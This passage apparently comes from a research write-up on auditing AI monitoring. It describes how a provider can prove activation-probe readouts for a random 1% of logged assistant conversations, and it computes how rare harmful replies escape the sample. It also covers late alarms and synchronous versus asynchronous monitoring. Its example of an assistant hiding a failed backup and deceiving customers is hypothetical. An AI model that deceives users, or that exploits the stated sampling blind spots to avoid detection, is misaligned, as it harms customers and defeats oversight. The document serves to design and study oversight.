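4. A proves the readouts for the selected entries.

In a log of a million entries, a customer can confirm that its conversation is included by checking about 20 hashes. The selected conversations can stay secret, because A can prove a readout for a committed entry without revealing the text. The fairness audit by Franzese and colleagues draws a sample of recorded client queries in a similar way, and the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues freezes its training records before the seed is revealed. Nobody seems to have built a log check for probe readouts.

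If a type of input appears $k$ times in the log, all of its occurrences escape selection with a probability of about $0.99^k$:

| Occurrences in the log | Chance that all escape selection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 299 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

If the probe catches only 80% of the bad replies, 373 of them must occur, instead of 299, for B to have a 95% chance of an alarm. Selecting a percentage of the log also works better than selecting a fixed number of entries. If A filled the log with harmless conversations, a fixed-size sample would include fewer real ones, but a 1% rate would keep each real conversation's chance of selection the same.

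The check is good at finding common problems, but it has a 99% chance of missing a single catastrophic input. A would have to prove 95% of the log to have a 95% chance of catching an input that appears only once. A could instead prove every conversation in which the assistant can do serious damage, for example by making payments or deleting files, and 1% of the rest. This helps only if the parties can identify the dangerous conversations in advance by a rule that the proof can check, such as one based on which tools the assistant used.

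An alarm may also come too late. If a trigger appears ten times a day, B needs about 30 days for a 95% chance of selecting at least one case, and by then the assistant may have deceived about 300 customers. Even a check of the entire log takes place after the event. If the assistant hides a failed backup at nine in the morning and the customer deletes the original files at ten, a proof at midnight can't prevent the loss.

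To prevent such harm, A has to compute the readout before it sends the reply, and hold back any reply whose readout is above the threshold. Großmann calls this synchronous monitoring, as opposed to asynchronous monitoring, which reviews actions afterwards. Synchronous monitoring adds almost no delay, because the model computes the activations anyway. A can prove later that it did this correctly, but until B receives the proof, it has to trust A's claim that the monitor was running.
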